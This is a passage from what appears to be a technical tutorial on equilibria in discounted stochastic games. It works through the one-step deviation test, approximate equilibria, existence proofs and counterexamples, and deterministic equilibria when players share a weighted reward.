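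For this reason, solving the continuation games of a failed proposal doesn't necessarily give an equilibrium. When both players of the keep-or-send game always keep, the continuation games have a single solution, in which player 1 sends and player 2 keeps. But switching to that solution changes the values, and player 2 then prefers to send. Anyone who proposes a new joint policy has to compute its values and test it again.

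Games with a fixed last round avoid this circularity because players can work backwards from that round. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) can therefore define a Markov perfect equilibrium of a finite-horizon game recursively, as a Nash equilibrium of the continuation game in every state and round.

### The equilibrium of the keep-or-send game

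Let player 1 send with probability p in state 1, and let player 2 send with probability q in state 2. If both players randomise, each must be indifferent between keeping and sending, which is enough to find all four values and both probabilities.

Start with player 1 in state 1. Keeping brings 1 now and leaves play in state 1, and its action value must equal the value of the state:

V₁(1) = 1 + ¾V₁(1), so V₁(1) = 4.

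Sending brings nothing now and moves play to state 2. It must be worth the same:

V₁(1) = ¾V₁(2), so V₁(2) = 16/3.

Player 1 has no choice in state 2, so the value there depends on what player 2 does. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets 3 + ¾ × 16/3 = 7. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets ¾ × 4 = 3. The average must be 16/3:

7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3, so q = 5/12.

The equations for player 2 have the same form. Indifference in state 2 requires V₂(2) = 1 + ¾V₂(2), which gives V₂(2) = 4, and V₂(2) = ¾V₂(1), which gives V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 gets ¾ × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps and 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends. So

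4(1 − p) + 6p = 16/3, and p = 2/3.

Player 1 therefore sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, as Zinkevich and colleagues report.

| | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Action value of keeping | Action value of sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (chooses in state 1) | 4 | 16/3 | 4 | 4 |
| Player 2 (chooses in state 2) | 16/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No action value exceeds the value of its state, so each player's policy is a best response from every state. Each player's probability is the one that makes the other player indifferent. Player 1's probability of 2/3 therefore doesn't depend on player 1's own payoffs, and neither probability can be worked out from the action values alone, which are all 4.

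The one-step test also shows that there is no other stationary equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always keeps. Then V₂(2) = 4, and solving the equation for state 1 gives V₂(1) = 24p/(1 + 3p). Sending once beats keeping if ¾V₂(1) exceeds 4, which happens when p is above 2/3. So player 2's only best response is to keep if p is below 2/3 and to send if p is above it. By the same calculation, player 1's only best response is to send if q is below 5/12 and to keep if q is above it.

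If p were above 2/3, player 2 would always send, and player 1 would then always keep, which contradicts p being above 2/3. If p were below 2/3, player 2 would always keep, and player 1 would then always send, another contradiction. So p must be 2/3. Player 1 then mixes, which is a best response only if q is 5/12.

Both players would do better from state 1 if player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept. Their values would be 9 and 6, compared with 4 and 16/3 in equilibrium. The test only checks whether a player can gain by changing policy alone, so it doesn't detect gains that require both players to change theirs.

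### States that play never reaches

The one-step test also catches Nash equilibria that hold only from one starting state, like the one in the keep-or-send game that relied on an empty threat. Here is another, in a small entry game with discount factor 0.9:

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | player 1 | stay out | 1 | 3 | end |
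| A | player 1 | enter | 0 | 0 | B |
| B | player 2 | fight | 0 | 0 | end |
| B | player 2 | share | 2 | 1 | end |

("End" is a state with no choices and no further rewards.)

Suppose player 1 stays out and player 2 would fight in B. Starting from A, player 1 gets 1 by staying out and would get 0.9 × 0 = 0 by entering. Player 2 gets 3 and can't do better, because play never reaches B, the only state where player 2 has a choice. These policies form a Nash equilibrium of the game that starts in A.

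In B, however, player 2 gets 0 by fighting and 1 by sharing, so the joint policy fails the one-step test there. If player 2 instead fights with probability f, entering is worth 1.8(1 − f), which is at most 1 when f is at least 4/9. Every such f gives a Nash equilibrium from A that fails the test in B.

If player 1 enters and player 2 shares, both policies pass the check. In B, sharing gives player 2 a reward of 1 and fighting gives 0. In A, entering is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to player 1, and staying out is worth 1. This pair of policies is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, because player 2 must share in B, and player 1 then strictly prefers to enter. Starting from A, player 2 gets 0.9, whereas a believable threat to fight would have secured 3.

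Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, give a practical reason to care about such states. A shock can push a system into an unexpected state, as when network traffic suddenly surges or a robot drifts off its planned path. An equilibrium from one starting point does not guarantee that the players' policies still make sense after such a shock.

If every state s has a positive probability μ(s) of being the starting state, a policy is a best response from every state exactly when it is a best response on average over the random start, so checking the average is enough. If player i's current policy earns x less from state s than the policy that is best from every state, switching to that policy gains at least μ(s) × x on average, because it loses nothing from any other state. Barakat and colleagues show that the same equivalence holds in a wider class of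 games, where a player's objective doesn't have to be a sum of rewards.

A Nash equilibrium from a given starting distribution is Markov perfect if play under the joint policy reaches every state with positive probability, even if play cannot start in every state. If an action had a positive one-step gain in some state, the player could wait until play first reached that state, take the action once, and gain on average. In the mixed equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, play reaches both states from either one, so a Nash equilibrium from state 1 with those probabilities is also Markov perfect. In the entry game, by contrast, staying out prevents play from reaching B.

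With infinitely many states, a start distribution can't always give each state positive probability, so a policy may fail to be a best response on a set of states whose total probability is zero. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) deals with this case. Suppose that every set of states with zero probability under the start distribution also has zero probability of being reached by any transition. Then, under standard conditions, one can change the policies on such a set to obtain an equilibrium from every starting state.

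### Approximate equilibria

Computed policies rarely pass the test exactly, and sometimes they can't. Hansen and Nie constructed three-player games, with one player moving at a time, whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational values. The practical question is how much a player could gain by changing policy when the test narrowly fails.

Suppose that no one-step gain exceeds d, for any player, action or state. The total gain from a deviation is the discounted sum of its one-step gains, so it is at most

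d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ).

If no player can gain more than d from any state by changing one action and then returning to their policy, the joint policy is an approximate equilibrium with ε = d/(1 − γ). This bound holds for every deviation from every state, including deviations that use the history. Conversely, changing one action and then returning to the policy is itself a deviation, so no one-step gain exceeds ε in an ε-approximate equilibrium.

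The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 4 in the keep-or-send game, but it is 100 when γ is 0.99, so a tolerance that looks strict can allow a substantial gain. The same formula applies if all values are multiplied by 1 − γ, as long as d and ε are both on that scale.

If we round the equilibrium of the keep-or-send game to two decimals, player 1 sends with probability 0.67 and player 2 with probability 0.42. Player 1's value from state 1 is then 3.9749, and keeping has an action value of 3.9812, so the one-step gain is 0.0063. The bound on the total gain is 0.0251. Player 1 gains this full amount by always keeping, which is worth 4, because play then stays in state 1 and player 1 collects the same one-step gain in every round. Since this game reaches the bound, no smaller bound could hold for all games.

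Player 2's largest one-step gain, from sending in state 2, is 0.0027, so the bound on its total gain is 0.0109. Always sending gains 0.0054, less than the bound, because play spends part of the time in state 1, where player 2 has no choice to make.

Errors in the computed values add to d. If each value is off by at most η, each action value is off by at most γη, and each computed one-step gain by at most (1 + γ)η. These errors are usually easy to keep small. Zinkevich and colleagues looked for deterministic equilibria in random games by evaluating every deterministic joint policy with 1,000 rounds of iteration and accepting those within a tolerance of 0.0001. With their discount factor of 0.75, the iteration error is negligible. If the tolerance applies to one-step gains, no player in an accepted policy can gain more than 0.0004 by changing policy.

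Errors in the model itself are more serious. Subramanian and colleagues considered an exact equilibrium of an estimated game and asked how much a player could gain by deviating in the true one. On the scale that multiplies values by 1 − γ, their bound is

2(ε_r + γδR/(1 − γ)),

where ε_r is the largest error in any reward, R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest estimated rewards, and δ is the largest error in the transition probabilities from any state and joint action (half the sum of the absolute differences). With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and no error in the rewards, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 0.18. Values on this scale lie between 0 and 1, so that is a lot.

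A deterministic equilibrium can remain exact despite small errors in the rewards if every unused action is worse than the state's value by some margin m. Changing each reward by at most e changes values and action values by at most e/(1 − γ), so the policy remains an equilibrium if m is at least 2e/(1 − γ). In the entry game, the smallest margin is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which guarantees that entering and sharing remains an equilibrium under errors of up to 0.04 in each reward. (The actual limit is 0.27 if rewards after the end stay at zero, because the game lasts at most two rounds.) A mixed equilibrium has no such margin, since the actions it mixes have equal values. But Doraszelski and Escobar proved that in almost all finite stochastic games, small changes in payoffs move every equilibrium only slightly.

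In general, a small ε also doesn't establish that the players' values are close to those of an exact equilibrium. Subramanian and colleagues could not say whether the values have to be close. They did show that the values are close in two-player zero-sum games, where each player in an approximate equilibrium gets at least the value of the game minus that player's own ε.

Knowing ε and γ alone cannot guarantee that the values of an ε-equilibrium are close to those of an exact equilibrium. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1 a round and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.001, and the cooperator gets −0.001. If both always cooperate, each has a value of 10 and can gain at most 0.01 by deviating, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01. But the only exact equilibrium in stationary policies is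 mutual defection, with a value of 0. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller positive number brings ε as close to zero as one likes, but the values still differ by 10.

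## Proving that an equilibrium exists

Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Markov perfect equilibrium, though the players may have to randomise (Fink and Takahashi's theorem). A joint policy is such an equilibrium if it passes the one-step test, meaning that no player has a positive one-step gain in any state. A fixed-point theorem shows that a joint policy with this property exists.

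### The proof through Brouwer's theorem

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in finitely many dimensions into itself maps at least one point to itself. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The set of stationary joint policies meets these conditions because each policy is a finite list of probabilities, and an average of two such lists is another such list.

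The natural map, from each joint policy to the players' best responses, can change abruptly. In the keep-or-send game, player 2's best response switches from keeping to sending as soon as player 1 sends with a probability above 2/3. According to Barakat and colleagues, Fink handled such jumps with Kakutani's theorem, which allows a map to return a set of points. Farina instead uses a map that changes gradually, modelled on one that Nash used for one-round games.

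Let gᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ) equal the one-step gain gᵢ(s, aᵢ) when that gain is positive, and 0 otherwise. The map replaces each action probability by

πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) = [ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) + gᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ) ] / [ 1 + Gᵢ(s) ],

where Gᵢ(s) is the sum of gᵢ⁺(s, b) over all of player i's actions b. Actions with a positive gain become more likely, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1 again. For example, when player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, player 2's one-step gain from sending is 0.5. The map raises player 2's probability of sending from 0 to 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Player 1 would lose by keeping, so player 1's policy stays the same.

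The map is continuous if the players' values change continuously with the policies. In matrix form, player i's values solve (I − γP_π)Vᵢ = r_π, where P_π and r_π hold the transition probabilities and average rewards under the joint policy. Their entries are sums of products of action probabilities, so they change continuously with the policies. The matrix I − γP_π has an inverse because γ is below 1, so Vᵢ = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π changes continuously too.

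*Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (Mavroforas and Roosta, 2026) bounds how much values can change when the players' strategies change. Suppose no reward exceeds M in absolute value, and the probabilities of joint actions change by at most d in every state, where the change is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Then no value changes by more than 2Md/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

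Brouwer's theorem now supplies a joint policy that the map leaves unchanged. Multiplying out the formula at such a point gives

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) Gᵢ(s) = gᵢ⁺(s, aᵢ) for every action aᵢ.

Player i's one-step gains in a state average to zero under player i's own probabilities. The actions player i uses therefore can't all have positive gains, so at least one of them has gᵢ⁺ = 0. For that action, the right side is zero but πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is not, so Gᵢ(s) is zero. This means no action in state s has a positive gain. The same holds for every player and state, so the joint policy passes the one-step test and is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

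The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly may not lead to it. In the example, a second application raises player 2's probability of sending from 1/3 to 0.47, past the equilibrium value of 5/12 (about 0.42).

In this proof, allowing mixed policies makes the set of policies convex, finite state and action sets keep it closed, bounded and finite-dimensional, and discounting makes the values continuous. The action sets can be infinite, but they still need some restriction. For example, a single player who picks any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n has no best action, because a larger number always gives a higher reward. Later theorems therefore assume that action sets are compact (for subsets of ordinary space, closed and bounded) and that rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. Under those conditions, He and Sun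 note, an equilibrium also exists with countably many states.

### Shapley's proof for zero-sum games

Shapley's earlier proof for two players with opposed interests needs no fixed-point theorem as deep as Brouwer's, and it shows more. Start with any guess v(s) at what each state is worth to player 1. At state s, form the one-round game in which player 1 receives

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

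from player 2. A one-round zero-sum game has a single value, the most that player 1 can guarantee and the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. Let (Tv)(s) be that value.

If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the payoffs of the two one-round games differ by at most γd. A mixture that guarantees player 1 some amount in one game guarantees at least that amount minus γd in the other, so the values of the two games also differ by at most γd. T is therefore a contraction, like the one-player Bellman operator, and has exactly one fixed point v*. Suppose player 1 plays an optimal mixture of the one-round game built from v* in every state. Then, whatever player 2 does, the expected reward plus the expected discounted v* of the next state is at least the v* of the current state. Adding up the rounds, as in the proof for a single player, shows that player 1 gets at least v*. By the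 same argument, player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more than v*.

In Garrido-Merchán's alternating game, the one-round reward game has value 0 in state 0 and value 1 in state 1. The fixed point satisfies v(0) = 0.9v(1) and v(1) = 1 + 0.9v(0), so v(0) is about 4.737 and v(1) is about 5.263. Starting from a guess of zero in both states, each application of T reduces the largest error by a tenth, so 60 applications bring it below 0.01.

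With general rewards, a one-round game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so defining T requires choosing among them. Even when the equilibrium is unique, a tiny change in the guessed values can change the payoffs a lot. In state 2 of the keep-or-send game, player 2 is almost indifferent between keeping and sending near the equilibrium values, so a slight change in player 2's guessed values can change that player's choice and lower player 1's payoff from 7 to 3. T is therefore not a contraction, because it can turn a tiny difference into a difference of 4. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the variants of this iteration then in use can't find stationary equilibria in arbitrary games with general rewards.

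### A continuum of states

When the state is a real number, such as a price or a stock of capital, a policy is no longer a finite list of probabilities. If policies are described by their averages over small regions of states, values are not continuous in the policies. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, and two players alternate between left and right on the same thinner and thinner strips of states. Over any fixed interval, each player's policy approaches a fair coin toss. But the two players match in every state, while independent coin tosses would match only half the time.

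Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the theorem itself fails here, not just its proof. Levy's game has deterministic transitions, and only one player has a real choice in each state. The state consists of the player whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. The current player wants to match the next player's action if the first entry is +1 and do the opposite if it is −1. After each choice, the first entry drops off and another player moves.

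Suppose that in equilibrium every player picks one action with certainty. Reversing any single entry in the sequence, however far along, then reverses the current player's action. If the entries are fair coin tosses, any finite number of initial entries therefore gives no information about that action, because the next entry is equally likely to lead to either one. But a policy must be a measurable function of the state, or expected rewards would be undefined. Enough initial entries predict any measurable function almost perfectly, so no such equilibrium exists.

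Letting players mix actions doesn't give the game a stationary equilibrium. Each sequence has two possible predecessors, one beginning with +1 and one with −1, and Levy chose the rewards so that in at least one of them the player strictly prefers one action. The counterexample needs only finitely many players, because they can take turns in a cycle so long that discounting makes a player's next turn negligible. For small enough ε, the game also has no stationary ε-equilibrium, and slightly changing the rewards, transitions or discount factor doesn't create one. The game does have equilibria in policies with memory, by an older theorem.

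Economists often rule out such games by assuming that transitions are noisy, meaning that every transition has a density with respect to one fixed distribution. A stationary ε-equilibrium then exists for every ε > 0. Mavroforas and Roosta use a result of this kind for games with unbounded states, where the next state is a continuous function of the current state and actions, plus Gaussian noise.

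Exact equilibria can still fail to exist under this assumption. McLennan found an error in Levy's 2013 example of such a game, and *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) gives a replacement that works for every discount factor.

The state in the new game is a number t between 0 and 1. In each round, the game either ends or moves to a random larger value of t. Two of the eight players play a small game with infinitely many equilibria. The payoffs these equilibria give two other players trace three sides of a square, from (−1, 1) through (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (−1, −1). This path goes around (0, 0) without touching it. Arbitrarily small changes in the rewards can make any one corner the only equilibrium outcome.

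Another pair of players controls those changes, and their incentives lead them to choose whichever corner pushes the expected future payoffs further from zero as t rises. But future payoffs must be zero at t = 1, when the game is over, so no stationary equilibrium can satisfy both requirements. The contradiction could be avoided only if the controlling players were indifferent. Levy and McLennan prevent this by making these players' rewards depend on t through a function as jagged as the path of a Brownian motion. A smoothly changing future payoff can match such a function at almost no t.

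A condition due to He and Sun restores exact equilibria. The state is a pair (h, r), where r is a continuously distributed shock, such as the level of demand. In the simplest case, the density of the next state may depend on the next h but not on the next r. Players then care only about continuation values averaged over r.

The fixed-point argument needs the set of equilibrium payoffs in each continuation game to be convex, but it usually isn't. A public coin toss between equilibria would make it convex, but the result would be a correlated equilibrium. Under He and Sun's condition, the players can instead use one equilibrium for half of the possible shocks and another for the rest. The average payoff is the same as with the coin, and the policies depend only on the state.

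He and Sun call the general form a "decomposable coarser transition kernel". The density must be a finite sum

q(s′ | s, a) = Σⱼ qⱼ(s′, s, a) ρⱼ(s′),

where qⱼ ignores some of the detail in the next state s′, and ρⱼ ignores the current state and actions. The ignored detail must leave something to randomise with everywhere: no set of next states with positive probability may be one in which the qⱼ already distinguish everything. One application is a market in which two firms choose from a finite list of prices and the distribution of demand shocks depends on past prices. Each combination of past prices contributes a term to the sum, so a stationary equilibrium exists.

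### Long-run averages and safety objectives

Without discounting, values can jump when a probability changes only slightly, even if there are only a few states. When players care only about the long run, raising the probability that the game ends in each round from zero to one in a million can change their values sharply, because a game that would never end becomes certain to end eventually.

*Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) gives a three-player example that has no stationary equilibrium for this reason. In each round, the players simultaneously choose whether to continue or quit. While everyone continues, each player receives 0. Once anyone quits, the players receive the payoffs below in every round from then on.

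| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player likes it best when the player just before them in the cycle quits. Suppose the players quit with constant probabilities x, y and z.

- If nobody ever quits, anyone can gain by quitting.
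- If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting.
- If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and 0 by waiting, so player 1 quits at once. Player 2 then prefers to wait for the payoff of 3.
- If all three sometimes quit, none can do so with certainty, since the next player in the cycle would then never quit. All three must be indifferent. For player 1 this requires y = (2z + z²)/(1 + z²), which is larger than z. By symmetry, z must be larger than x, and x larger than y, which is impossible.

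The other cases follow by rotating the players. An equilibrium exists if the policies can depend on the round. In one equilibrium, player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in rounds 1, 4 and 7, player 2 in rounds 2, 5 and 8, player 3 in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and so on. The expected payoffs from the start are 1, 2 and 1. In round 1, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from continuing. Flesch and colleagues proved that all equilibria of the game cycle in this general way, and that even approximate stationary equilibria do not exist.

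With a discount factor of 0.99, the same game has a stationary equilibrium in which each player quits with probability about 0.0096 per round. Waiting postpones the payoffs, and discounting reduces their value. Under long-run averages, delay would not reduce the payoffs, so a player facing two opponents who quit that rarely could expect about 1.5 from waiting, compared with 0.99 from quitting.

The three-player game is an absorbing game, which means that play can leave only one state. *Three-Player Absorbing Games* (Solan, 1999) proves that every three-player absorbing game has an equilibrium payoff without discounting, so giving up stationarity is enough to restore existence in these games.

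A two-player game can lack a stationary equilibrium when the players have safety objectives, meaning that each player wins if play never leaves a given set of states. *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium* (Hansen and Raskin, 2019) gives an example in which two players take turns to quit or continue. If player 1 tries to quit, both players win with probability 1/2 and both lose with probability 1/4. If player 2 tries to quit, both win with probability 1/4 and both lose with probability 1/2. In either case, the attempt fails with the remaining probability of 1/4, and the other player moves next. Each time player 2 continues, player 2 loses with probability 1/4, but play goes on. If play never ends, player 1 wins and player 2 loses.

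If player 2 never quits, player 1 wins for certain by never quitting either, so player 2 would rather quit. If player 2 quits with any positive probability, play is sure to end, and player 1 does better by always quitting. But if player 1 always quits, player 2 should never quit, because continuing gives a winning chance of 8/13 from the start, while always quitting gives 3/5. So there is no stationary equilibrium.

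The cause is again a jump in a player's probability of winning. When player 2 never quits, player 1 wins with probability 2/3 by quitting with any positive probability, and with probability 1 by never quitting. Unlike the three-player game, this one has approximate stationary equilibria, for example when player 1 always quits and player 2 quits with a tiny probability. One bit of memory is enough for an exact equilibrium, in which players 1 and 2 quit with probabilities 4/7 and 1/4 until player 2 has lost, and never quit afterwards.

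### A proof through gradients

Barakat and colleagues gave a new existence proof in 2026 that also covers objectives other than sums of rewards. Choose a random start in which every state s has positive probability μ(s), and let Uᵢ be player i's average value over that start. The slope of Uᵢ with respect to one of player i's action probabilities is

∂Uᵢ/∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = D(s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ),

where D(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The map moves every player's policy a small step in the direction of that player's slopes, and then projects the result back to the nearest list of valid probabilities. It is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point, where no player can gain to first order by shifting probability between actions.

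For an arbitrary function, such a point could be a local maximum with higher values elsewhere. Barakat and colleagues rule this out by proving that the gain from any change of policy is at most C times the largest first-order gain. With ordinary rewards, this holds because both gains are sums of the same one-step gains, weighted by visits under the new policy for the full gain and under the old policy for the first-order gain. Under any policy, each state s has between μ(s) and 1/(1 − γ) expected discounted visits, so C is at most 1/((1 − γ) × the smallest μ(s)). In the keep-or-send game with an even chance of starting in either state, this bound is 8. If the largest first-order gain is zero, no change of policy gives a positive gain, so the fixed point is an equilibrium for this random start.

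In the wider class of games, a player's objective can depend on how often play visits each state and how often the players use each action there. A player might want to spread visits evenly, or to imitate an expert's pattern of visits. Best responses then need not form a convex set, and the usual recursion for values does not hold, so the older proofs don't apply. Barakat and colleagues assume that the objective is concave in the visit frequencies. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the gain from a new policy is at most the gain measured along the tangent. The tangent is linear in the frequencies, so it is an ordinary sum of rewards and the argument above applies.

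Extending the existence proof from one random start to every state takes another step. Barakat and colleagues start the game in a chosen state with probability 1 − ε, take an equilibrium for each ε, and let ε shrink to zero. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is an equilibrium from the chosen state. Another state could produce a different limit, so this argument alone doesn't give one joint policy that is an equilibrium from every state. With ordinary rewards, such a policy is easy to get, because in an equilibrium for a random start that includes every state, each player's policy is already a best response from each state.

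Barakat and colleagues state the same conclusion for non-additive objectives, but there it is false, even with one player. Suppose play starts in A or B, moves to C, and then stays forever in X or Y, whichever the player chooses at C. With γ = 1/2, half of the discounted time falls in the starting state, a quarter in C and a quarter in X or Y. Let the player maximise

−(share of time in X − ½ × share of time in A)²,

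which is smooth and concave. From A, the best share for X is 1/4, so the player should always choose X. From B, the best share is 0, so the player should always choose Y. A stationary policy must do the same at C in both cases, so none is best from every state. If a fair coin decides the start, the best policy chooses X half the time, which is wrong from both A and B. The 2026 proof therefore establishes a Nash equilibrium for a given random start in the wider class, and a Markov perfect equilibrium only when rewards add up over time.

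### Uniqueness and determinism

Fink and Takahashi's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but there may be more. Two players who repeatedly choose left or right, and each receive 1 whenever they match, have three stationary equilibria: both always choose left, both always choose right, or both toss a fair coin. The coin-toss equilibrium gives each player half as much, on average, as either of the others. The small game inside Levy and McLennan's example has infinitely many equilibria when played on its own. Shapley's argument proves that the values are unique, but it applies only to the zero-sum case, and even then several policies may achieve them.

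The theorem doesn't guarantee a deterministic equilibrium either. Deterministic policies are isolated points and don't form a convex set, so Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to them alone. Every player has a deterministic best response to any stationary policies of the others, but there may be no deterministic joint policy in which all players are best responding at once. In the keep-or-send game, best responses cycle through all four deterministic joint policies, so none of them is an equilibrium.

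## Deterministic equilibria when all players maximise the same weighted sum

Every deterministic joint policy in the keep-or-send game leaves one player able to gain by changing their own policy. But a finite stochastic game always has a deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium if all players maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's rewards with the same discount factor. At least one such equilibrium also achieves, from every state, the highest weighted sum that any joint policy can achieve.

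### The theorem and its proof

Choose weights w₁, …, wₙ and combine the rewards into one:

r_w(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + … + wₙrₙ(s, a).

Each player now maximises the expected discounted sum of r_w instead of their own rewards. Control engineers call a game with one reward for everyone a stochastic team. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) defines it as a game in which all players have the same cost function and the same discount factor.

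The weights can be any numbers, including zero or negative ones, and multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not change a player's best responses. Partners who receive 70% and 30% of a firm's profits therefore maximise the same weighted sum, although their incomes differ. The theorem does not cover players whose weights are in different proportions.

The proof has four steps.

**A weighted sum of rewards gives the same weighted sum of values.** Write V_w(s; π) for the expected discounted sum of r_w under the joint policy π. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

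V_w(s; π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) ] = w₁V₁(s; π) + … + wₙVₙ(s; π).

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, use this identity to turn a decision problem with several objectives into one with a single reward. The identity relies on all players having the same γ, because otherwise no single factor γᵗ multiplies the whole sum.

**A planner who controls everyone has a deterministic optimum.** Imagine one planner who picks the whole joint action in every state. This planner faces a Markov decision process whose actions are the joint actions of the game, and the best achievable values solve

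v*(s) = max over a of [ r_w(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′) ].

As in the proof that a single player has a stationary best response, the equation has exactly one solution, v*, and no policy is worth more than v*(s) from any state s. The planner gets v*(s) by picking a maximising joint action d(s) in each state s.

**The optimum splits into one policy per player.** The joint action d(s) is a list (d₁(s), …, dₙ(s)), and player i's policy is to choose dᵢ(s) in state s. All players see the state, so together they carry out the planner's policy without communicating. Some randomised plans cannot be split this way, because the players randomise independently.

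**No player can gain by deviating.** Suppose player i switches to another policy while the others keep theirs. The planner could also have chosen the resulting joint policy, so its value from any state s is at most v*(s). Each player's original policy is therefore a best response from every state, and the original joint policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

The last step also shows that several players cannot gain by deviating at once, even if they coordinate, which is more than the definition of equilibrium requires. The same reasoning shows that if a joint policy comes within ε of v* in every state, no player can gain more than ε by changing policy.

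The result is standard in research on teams. *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (2021) uses the players' average payoff, which gives each of n players a weight of 1/n, and notes that every optimal team policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) uses the term "efficient stationary equilibrium" for an equilibrium that reaches the highest common value.

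A common reward helps even more when there are infinitely many states, because players with different rewards may then have no stationary equilibrium, as Levy's example shows. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) applies the same one-planner argument to general state spaces. If the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and the joint action, among other conditions, the team has a stationary optimum that picks one joint action in each state.

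### The keep-or-send game with common weights

Put a weight of w on player 1's reward and 1 − w on player 2's, with w between 0 and 1. The common reward is then:

| State | Action | Weighted reward | Both rewards simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | w | 1 |
| 1 | send | 3(1 − w) | 3 |
| 2 | keep | 1 + 2w | 4 |
| 2 | send | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. Play then settles in state 2, so

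V_w(2) = 4(1 + 2w) = 4 + 8w,

V_w(1) = 3(1 − w) + ¾(4 + 8w) = 6 + 3w.

The players' own values from state 1 under this joint policy were 9 and 6, and their weighted sum, 9w + 6(1 − w), equals 6 + 3w.

The one-step test shows when this is an equilibrium. If player 1 kept once in state 1, the result would be worth w + ¾(6 + 3w) = 4.5 + 3.25w, which is less than 6 + 3w for every w up to 1. If player 2 sent once in state 2, the result would be worth ¾(6 + 3w) = 4.5 + 2.25w. Keeping is at least as good if

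4 + 8w ≥ 4.5 + 2.25w, which means w ≥ 2/23, or about 0.087.

If w is at most 2/23, both players always sending is an equilibrium. The common value is then 48(1 − w)/7 from state 1 and 36(1 − w)/7 from state 2. At w = 2/23, player 2 can keep, send or mix. Player 1 sends for every value of w.

The threshold is low because sending hurts player 1 much more than it helps player 2. Sending once instead of keeping raises player 2's value from 4 to 4.5 but lowers player 1's from 12 to 6.75. Player 2 therefore keeps even if player 1's reward has only a tenth of the total weight.

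When the two rewards are added with weight 1 each, always keeping in state 2 is worth 4 × 4 = 16, and sending in state 1 is worth 3 + ¾ × 16 = 15. The alternatives are worse, since keeping once in state 1 is worth 12.25 and sending once in state 2 is worth 11.25.

These are equilibria of the game with the common reward, not of the original game. If each player cares only about their own rewards, player 2 still gains 0.5 by sending once. Maximising the players' total reward therefore gives an equilibrium only if the players pursue that total.

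The choice of weights also depends on the units of the rewards. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling one player's rewards can change the policy that maximises the sum, although it doesn't change what that player wants. In the keep-or-send game, multiplying player 2's rewards by c before adding them has the same effect as setting w to 1/(1 + c). Once c exceeds 10.5, the optimal policy for player 2 changes from keeping to sending, so switching player 2's rewards from euros to cents (c = 100) would be enough. A deterministic equilibrium exists with either unit, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of weights.

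With a common reward, every equilibrium of the keep-or-send game is optimal. Only one player chooses in each state, so checking that player's actions covers all joint actions. A joint policy that passes the one-step test therefore satisfies the planner's equation and is optimal. This holds for every common-reward game in which the players move one at a time.

### Combining values in other ways

The last three steps of the proof work for any reward r(s, a) that all players share, whether or not it is a weighted sum. For example, the common reward could be the lower of two players' rewards in each round, or a sum whose weights depend on the state. The steps may not apply when players maximise a non-linear combination of their values, because such a combination is generally not the value of any common reward.

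Take a repeated choice with a single state. One action pays the two players (1, 0) and the other pays (0, 1). Player 1 makes the choice, and both players want to maximise the lower of their two values. With γ = ¾, the options compare as follows:

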